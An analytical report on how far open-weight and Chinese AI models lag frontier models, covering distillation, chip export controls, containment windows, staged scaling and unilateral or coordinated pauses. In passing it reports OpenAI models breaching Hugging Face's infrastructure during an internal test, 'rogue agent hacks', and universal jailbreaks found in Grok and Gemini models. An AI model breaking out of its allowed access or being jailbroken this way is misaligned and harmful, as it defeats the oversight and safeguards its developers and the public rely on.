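Announcing a result helps a leader's rivals catch up, because they then know that it is achievable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

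Sometimes clues come before a model's release. SemiAnalysis mentions two that pointed to o1. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI systems that plan ahead in games.

Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Working out which details matter takes longer. DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, which was probably close to the fastest possible.

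### People who change employers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and they move both to and from the leading companies. Epoch AI gives the example of people who left OpenAI for Mistral, a much poorer company, but notes that many others leave universities for the richest companies. The leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salary is still worth about twice as much after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

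DeepSeek relied little on people returning from abroad. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly made a point of recruiting home-grown researchers, according to *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Staff movement is therefore a weak explanation for how Chinese developers in particular keep up.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

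The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year, so a follower can reach last year's frontier with far less compute than the leader used. The cost of running such a model also falls. According to Epoch AI, open-weight developers now train on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla study found would minimize training compute. They spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to work with parameters stored in four bits each, which saves memory.

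Lambert suspects that the relation between compute and performance also keeps the lag short. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount, however much a developer already has. A rough formula for the lag follows from this. Effective compute means compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose that the leader has R times as much of it as the follower, and that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when Gᵗ = R, so

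lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

If Kimi K3 used six times the compute of Kimi K2, Moonshot's effective compute grew about sixteenfold in the year between them. If the leaders' effective compute grows at the same pace, a tenfold compute gap means a lag of ten months. Most measured lags on general tests are shorter, so followers probably have some advantage that this calculation leaves out. That advantage may come from tuning for public benchmarks or from distillation.

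### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns to copy the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Closed services reveal few of these probabilities, so outsiders train the student on the teacher's finished text.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways to use a stronger "teacher" model's output to train a "student" model. The teacher can write example tasks with good solutions for the student to imitate. It can show its step-by-step reasoning, which teaches more than the answer alone, though many US developers now hide it. It can remove errors and duplicates from other training data. And it can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. This grading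 matters most on long tasks, such as rewriting a large piece of software in another language, because a simple program can check a sum but only a strong model can judge whether the rewritten software still works properly.

A model may need many failed attempts to find a good solution to a hard problem, but a student model can learn from the solution without repeating the failures. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In it, a former Alibaba engineer similarly says that one expensive query to an American model can supply training material that a Chinese team reuses many times. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train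 an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation is legal and common. OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it to build a competitor, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict, and about getting access through false accounts.

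### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, lists the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to four Chinese companies. CNAS reports that Lambert estimated the first 16 million exchanges, which covered every company except Alibaba, at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column applies the same number of tokens per exchange to each company.

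| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 330 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |

These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and they cover only activity it detected on its own services. The amounts are large. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions to train R1, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model.

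The figures do not show that distillation decides who leads. MiniMax collected nearly four times as much from Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot built the stronger models. The amount DeepSeek was detected collecting was smaller than R1's own set of examples.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The White House had made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July while defending open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

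US Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Anthropic, which has its own reasons to stress distillation, also credits Chinese developers' talent and their use of loopholes in export controls.

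### How many months does distillation save?

Nobody has measured how much distillation helps Chinese models catch up. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and each training run at today's scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. These models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers distilled the most easily extracted skills from US models, or because they worked hardest on skills that customers pay for. mtslive wanted a metric showing how much of each foreign model's ability comes from US models, but found only a rough personal estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech.

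Epoch AI has collected indirect evidence on how much compute distillation saves. The US institute Ai2 used distillation as one step in making Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other steps also helped, so distillation saved at most sixfold there. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts a follower's compute needs several-fold, but by less than the tenfold needed to cancel the leaders' advantage. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

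The formula above turns that guess into months, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and sixteenfold yearly growth:

| Compute saved by distillation | Lag | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 months | 0 |
| Twofold | 7.0 months | 3.0 |
| Threefold | 5.2 months | 4.8 |
| Fivefold | 3.0 months | 7.0 |

A threefold compute saving from distillation would be worth about 4.8 months, which is close to the lag that general tests find. That agreement is weak support for the estimate, because the assumed growth rate of effective compute is also a guess. If effective compute grew only sixfold a year, the same saving would be worth 7.4 months. Distillation could plausibly save followers several months, but an estimate of one month or ten would also be hard to refute.

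Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. The later stages of training now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mostly from its own attempts. A follower then needs practice tasks and the computers to run them, which copied text cannot replace. Chinese developers can buy some of those tasks abroad, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count this as one of the ways Chinese models depend on the United States.

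### Blocked access and withheld models

In November 2026, US companies' defences against distillation seem to have delayed a major Chinese model for the first time. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, that month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said Z.ai missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the source is right, the delay is evidence against the view in Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that changes in access to distillation will not determine how far behind open models are.

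The safeguards against distillation have gaps. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the provider's privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing the requests. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model. To lengthen the lag much, US companies would therefore have to stop nearly all of the strongest followers from distilling their models.

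Withholding a model from the public is a more reliable way to prevent distillation, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot query. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The published lag might still shrink, because researchers measure it from public releases.

### Tighter limits on chips

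A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences that restrict how much advanced American computing power Chinese companies can use in data centres abroad. Renting computing power there had been a way around the ban on importing the chips. According to The Business Times, Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model is stalling too.

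Longer intervals between followers' releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the leaders on release day as before, because the average is the lag on release day plus half the interval. If the lag depends on one developer's releases, moving from a release every six months to one every twelve adds three months to the average lag and six to the peak. Releases by other developers in between would reduce these increases.

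A growing gap in training compute would lengthen the lag. By the same formula as before, each threefold increase in the leader's advantage adds nearly five months. In April Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the gap between US and Chinese models would narrow much over the next two to three years, because US companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export controls held Chinese developers back. Epoch quotes Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, as saying that the gap may be "widening".

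Leaders can also use their own models to speed up their research, and they have more chips to run them on. Epoch AI considered this effect modest in April but expected it to grow within a few years. It could then lengthen the lag even if the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' compute stayed the same.

### Learning from users

Lambert considers learning from users' work the first technical area in which closed developers could clearly pull away. Millions of people use tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their jobs, on problems that nobody would think to put in a benchmark. A developer that sees which attempts succeed can train on them, perhaps continuously. A developer of open-weight models learns less, because customers who run a model on their own machines send no data back.

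USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes an advantage for China, whose factories can use open models and collect data from physical work that developers can then use to improve the models. Export controls on chips are poorly suited to preventing this, because open models take less computing power to deploy. But the industrial skills that models gain this way may not help much with the office work and programming that most lag estimates measure.

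### Chinese developers that stop publishing

If the best Chinese developers kept their weights private, open-weight models would fall further behind, even though Chinese models would not. By Raschka's measurements of 3 December, the open-weight lag would have been 177 days instead of 93, because Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open-weight model.

Alibaba has moved towards closed models with Qwen3-Max and Qwen4-Max. Baidu, a Chinese search company, did the opposite, releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly after keeping its earlier models closed, and cited DeepSeek's example. Meta campaigned for open models in 2024, moved towards closed ones after Llama 4, and now offers both. Official support for openness remains strong in China. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the hosts interpret a July 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping as a firm statement in favour of keeping models open.

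Funding may determine whether the lag shrinks or grows. In Interconnects, Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later. A company that needs revenue has a strong reason to sell access and keep the weights private. Lambert also expects governments and businesses that don't want to depend on a few American companies to find new ways to fund open models.

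### The case for a shorter lag

Followers have repeatedly done better than their resources would suggest. Chow (2026) notes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the US lead at three years or more when export controls began in October 2022. Lambert, who has long expected the closed developers to pull ahead, was surprised that they didn't in the second half of 2025 or the first half of 2026. If tenfold compute didn't widen the gap then, it may not do so in 2027.

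SemiAnalysis makes the most developed argument for convergence, that each round of catching up has been shorter than the last. Three rounds are too few to establish a rate, but the mechanism is sound and doesn't depend on distillation. Followers can see more of the new method each time, since agents act in ordinary software that anyone can examine. They also start each round closer to the leader. R1, for example, was closer to o1 than Llama 2 was to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

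Followers have the best chance of staying close in programming. Lambert points to abundant public code and automatic tests, which together let a developer train a model without outside help. Programming is also the skill that customers pay for most readily. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. However, part of the income from that demand goes to hosts such as Fireworks rather than to the developers who trained the models.

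Chinese developers may also overcome the chip shortage. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, it would offset much of the delay to GLM-5.5. CEPA argues that export controls cannot hold indefinitely and that China will reach advanced AI anyway, probably within a few years.

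### The forecasts so far

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted parity within the year, while stressing that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. Other forecasts have expected the lag to hold or grow, and several have now been open long enough to compare with events:

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
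| RAND | May 2025 | Chinese models match US ones during 2025 | Wrong: nearly 9 ECI points behind in November 2025 |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Open models stay 6 to 9 months behind | Too long for most public tests, about right for private ones |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | US–China gap unlikely to narrow much in 2 to 3 years | Still open |
| Doubleword's trend line | June 2026 | Open models draw level on 3 December 2026 | Wrong: 93 days behind |
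| Interconnects | Mid-2026 | US closed developers clearly draw ahead | Not yet on general indexes |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | A Chinese model reaches Mythos Preview's level between December 2026 and March 2027 | Still open |

The two forecasts that have clearly failed both predicted parity, and the expected divergence has not appeared on general indexes either.

The newest forecasts assume that conditions changed in November. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) says that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still maturing chips and software, and the crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same pressures. Nine months is plausible. In the formula, losing the whole benefit of a threefold saving from distillation lengthens the lag from about five months to ten. Before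 any of the November measures, Lambert had already estimated a lag of six to nine months. But the Chinese companies' own warnings come from anonymous sources, and the new rule is only weeks old.

On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 1 September 2026, so the open-weight lag will reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if no open-weight model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro before then. Moonshot's next major model would arrive in January 2027 if the company keeps to its usual six-month interval. If the interval were twelve months, the model would arrive in July, and the lag would depend on whether GLM-5.5 or another open-weight model had arrived first.

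## How long could staged scaling or a unilateral pause keep a capability contained?

After a leading developer trains a more capable model, it will probably be six to ten months before anyone can download an equally capable one, though another closed developer may have one within weeks. Both estimates are simple arithmetic on lags and score gaps. It is harder to decide which follower to count and whether it would keep advancing if the leader stopped.

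### The containment window

The containment window is the time from the day the leader first has a capability to the day someone outside its control has it:

window = time the leader holds the model before release + lag between the releases

The lag here is the forward-looking one, because a follower has to reach a fixed level. To begin with, suppose that "someone outside its control" means anyone who can download an open-weight model. The formula also assumes that:

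- followers progress at the same speed whatever the leader does;
- nobody steals the leader's weights, which would end the window that day;
- the leader keeps its own model under control;
- a general capability score is a fair guide to the ability in question.

SemiAnalysis put the end of Claude Mythos's training 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, or about 15 February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* fits that date, since it describes a March poll of staff who were already working with Mythos Preview. On the Artificial Analysis index, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the window.

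| Who could use a model of this level | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 15 February to 7 April | 51 |
| Selected organisations as well | 7 April to 9 June | 63 |
| Anyone, through Anthropic's service | 9 June to 4 November | 148 |
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | From 4 November | Window closed after 262 days |

That is 8.6 months. The window for building exploits was shorter if GLM-5.3 counts as a near-match for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, a little over six months after Mythos Preview finished training.

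Holding a model back keeps it from competitors and customers, but the developer can still lose control of it. During an internal test in summer 2026, several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

### A leader that stops

If the leader stops scaling and the followers continue, the window depends on how much ground they have to cover:

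window = score gap ÷ followers' speed

Epoch AI's average gap in early 2026 was 8 ECI points. If followers keep improving at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, they would take almost seven months to reach the leader's current level. The gap's 90% confidence interval, 7 to 11 points, gives a range of 6.0 to 9.4 months. If the leader has an unreleased model two months ahead of its public one, its lead is 2.3 points larger, and the central estimate rises to nearly nine months.

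If followers progress independently of the leader, a pause by the leader does not change when they reach its present level. It delays only more capable models, which then appear once a follower has caught up and gone further. The delay can be at most as long as the leader's lead, and the leader can use that lead only once.

### Scaling in stages

Staged scaling uses up the same lead as a pause, but in smaller amounts. If the leader trains as fast as its followers between tests but halts for six weeks to test each new stage, each halt shortens its lead by six weeks. Adding two months of internal lead to a four-month lag gives a window of six months (26 weeks), and adding it to an eight-month lag gives ten months (43 weeks).

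The table shows how many weeks remain between the end of each test and the day followers reach that stage's capability:

| Stage | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 37 |
| 2 | 14 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 19 |
| 5 | None | 13 |
| 6 | None | 7 |
| 7 | None | 1 |

A developer can fit four stages into the shorter lag and six into the longer one, with room for a seventh only if no test overruns by more than a week. It also needs time to act on the results. If the fourth test under the shorter lag reveals a serious flaw, the developer has two weeks to fix it before others have the same capability. A developer that wants at least eight weeks after each test can fit three stages into the shorter lag and five into the longer one.

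How long those stages last depends on their size. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, called for a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of later improvements. With one test every six months, the four stages would last about two years. If a developer instead halted before every major release, and released models as often as Anthropic and OpenAI have, the four stages would last about one year.

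A developer can also reduce the delay from testing. It can train the next stage while it tests the current one, at the risk of having to discard the new model, or replace some of the halts with continuous monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If a developer had a 20% overhead on all its compute, and effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, the overhead would cause a one-time delay of about 24 days, which is less than the delay from one six-week test.

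### When the next developer is also closed

Other closed developers usually match a leading model sooner than open-weight developers do. In Epoch AI's September scores, 13 reasoning models had led the index in turn. Another closed developer had matched 12 of them, after a median of a little over 100 days (range 16 to 216). Open-weight models had matched ten, after a median of more than seven months.

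These are nine of the 13. The last column counts from the day the weights came out.

| Frontier model | Next closed developer to match it | Days | First open-weight model to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI, September 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | Qwen3 Thinking | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | o3 | 16 | Qwen3 Thinking | 116 |
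| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 | 23 | Kimi K3 | 251 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | Kimi K3 | 228 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | None by 13 August | Over 161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 47 | None by 13 August | Over 112 |

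Some of the longer waits would have been shorter if a rival had scored slightly higher. xAI's Grok 4 missed o3's score by 0.15 points only 84 days after o3's release, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.09 points after 56 days. An open-weight model matched a score before any rival closed developer only once, when DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-mini's five weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

The same scores show how much depends on who stops. At the start of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points. If the developers in the first column had halted then and everyone else had continued at 14 points a year, the best remaining model would have needed this long to reach Fable 5's level:

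| Who stops | Best model among the rest | Points behind | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| All US developers | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and all Chinese developers | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| All US and Chinese developers | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral) | 20.0 | 17.1 |

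If Anthropic alone had paused, OpenAI would have caught up in about three weeks. If both had paused, adding the other US developers would not have contained the capability any longer, because Kimi K3 already scored higher than anything Google, Meta or xAI had released. The delay becomes much longer only if developers in both the US and China pause. The 17-month estimate for that case is probably too short, since Mistral's medium-sized models had been gaining about seven points a year, half the speed the table assumes.

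These gaps are a snapshot, and each score could be off by two or three points, which would change a gap by about two months. They also count only public models. Google's best model in the table dated from February, but its Gemini 4 Carbon was first in one ranking by November, so in August Google may have been much closer to the lead than the table's gap of nearly seven months suggests.

### Losing the lead and losing containment

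A capability is no longer contained once people the leading developer cannot supervise have it. That can happen while the developer still leads, and a rival can pass the developer before it happens. In September 2026 Anthropic led the general indexes but wrote that open models with hacking ability close to Mythos Preview's had arrived. If Anthropic had stopped alone in August, OpenAI would have taken the lead in three weeks, but the window before open-weight models caught up would still have been about four months.

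When a rival closed developer gains a capability, it has spread to one more company but not to everyone, because the developer can monitor its users and repair its safeguards. How much that helps depends on the company. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By contrast, SaferAI could not finish its hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently.

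For dangers that a developer can manage by monitoring and filtering, such as customers asking for help with attacks, the relevant window is the time open-weight models take to catch up. If the danger is that some developer will train a model it cannot control, the relevant window is the time the nearest rival takes to catch up, whether its models are open or closed, and that may be only weeks.

### Followers that depend on the leader

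The assumption most open to dispute is that followers progress at their own speed. mtslive considers it very plausible that tools for pacing US models would also slow open models elsewhere, much as tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest for China. Conversely, Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that a leader that accelerates often speeds up its competitors too, because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google.

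Suppose that a certain share of the followers' speed comes from the leader's advances and disappears when the leader stops. For an 8-point gap:

| Share of followers' speed that disappears | Speed in points a year | Window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6.9 months |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 9.1 months |
| Half | 7 | 13.7 months |
| Three quarters | 3.5 | 27.4 months |

If half of the followers' progress depends on the leader, a pause would keep a capability contained for twice as long as the lag suggests. Nobody has measured the share. The nearest thing to an experiment came in 2023 and 2024, when the frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4 and the followers did not slow down. On Epoch AI's scores, the best closed model gained less than four points between March 2023 and July 2024. Meta's open-weight models gained 19 points between LLaMA-65B in February 2023 and Llama 3.1-405B, a rate of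 nearly 14 a year.

The comparison is imperfect because Meta had far more computing power than the Chinese developers have now, and because GPT-4 was on sale throughout, so anyone could train on its outputs. If a leader pauses after releasing its best model, followers can keep distilling from that model until they are nearly level with it. Their dependence on the leader would slow them mainly after that point. The leader benefits more from pausing while its strongest model is still unreleased, because followers can't distill from it.

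If followers depend on learning from the leader's models, a pause is therefore more useful for delaying new capabilities than for containing one that is already public. Even then, the delay depends on the nearest closed rival stopping too, because followers could otherwise learn from that rival's models.

### How governments and developers use the lag

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders and, based on its cyber tests, describes that time as short. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

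In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview to selected organisations, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used systems. Anthropic reports that patching flaws then replaced finding them as the bottleneck. A six-month window is plenty of time for such a model to find flaws, but it may be too short for people to write the repairs, test them and get users to install them, because the model's speed doesn't make that work much faster.

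Developers use the lag differently, as a condition on their own promises. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to bring the risks of its models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes the strongest promises conditional on rivals. They apply to what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. In the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* Anthropic distinguishes three situations:

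| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at comparable cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

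The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival. In August 2026 Anthropic was less than one ECI point ahead of OpenAI, so under similar conditions the promise might last for weeks. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February rewrite as promising safety only when Anthropic is in the lead. That is too harsh for the July text, which also promises delay when every competitor is careful. But it fits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is less careful, because Anthropic has promised no delay in that case. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies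 will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI has a similar clause with a different trigger. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open-weight release can meet this condition, so the lag of open-weight models is an estimate of how long it will be before OpenAI could adjust its strictest requirements under the clause.

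### The case that a pause alone buys little

Anthropic has made the fullest case against a unilateral pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it argues that if one careful developer stops, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In *When AI builds itself*, it adds that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front and would not start the wider deliberation Anthropic thinks is missing. Lawfare agrees that a single company would accomplish little by pausing, but says a joint pause by the leading developers may be a responsible way to let alignment research and regulation catch up.

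The scores support the part of the argument about who is in front. Rivals are a few weeks behind, so one company's halt would delay the frontier by a few weeks. The claim that the world would be less safe also depends on the rivals being less careful and on the paused company's safety work suffering without newer models, although that company could still study its strongest existing model. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion.

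Competition is the other obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that US companies and officials fear a one-sided slowdown would hand the frontier to China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, but each does better individually by not holding back. That description may be too hopeful, because a company in fifth place might not want a general halt at all and would see a leader's pause as its chance to catch up.

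Even Anthony Aguirre, a prominent advocate of slowing AI development who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

### The case for a few weeks or months

Two leading companies paused in the summer of 2026, which gives some evidence of what a short halt can achieve. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In that time it isolated the machines that run untrusted code, cut more of them off from the internet, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model's activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

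At the frontier's usual speed, a two-week pause sets the leader back about half an ECI point, much less than the uncertainty in any model's score. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. By the same arithmetic, long unilateral pauses look futile, but short ones seem to lose little ground. A short pause is worthwhile if the developer has a specific problem that it can fix in weeks.

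Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading companies. The dates don't show whether either company's pause influenced the other's, and Anthropic's followed incidents with its own models.

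Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and wanted companies to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

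The timing of a pause could change its value. Suppose automated research doubled the leader's speed to 28 points a year while followers stayed at 14. After six months, an 8-point gap would have grown to 15, and a pause would then last almost 13 months instead of seven. A leader that expects this has a reason to delay its pause, since its later models are also likely to be more dangerous and more useful for safety research. But it would have to notice in time when to pause, with its models improving twice as fast as before. Followers might also automate their research, in which case the gap would not widen.

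### Pausing together

The table of who stops shows why many of these authors argue for coordination. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for coordination, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Zvi endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and calls it the most important open letter in years. Axios quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, as writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

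Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says this would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way for each to check on the others, and agreement on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Companies in the same country would also need to know that they may lawfully agree to hold back, since competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.

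Verifying that others have paused is the hardest part. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The arms-control treaties it cites as precedents took decades to build. Followers' training runs are also smaller, which makes them harder to detect. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could, in theory, complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in under three days, so inspectors looking only for runs as large as the leading companies' would miss it.
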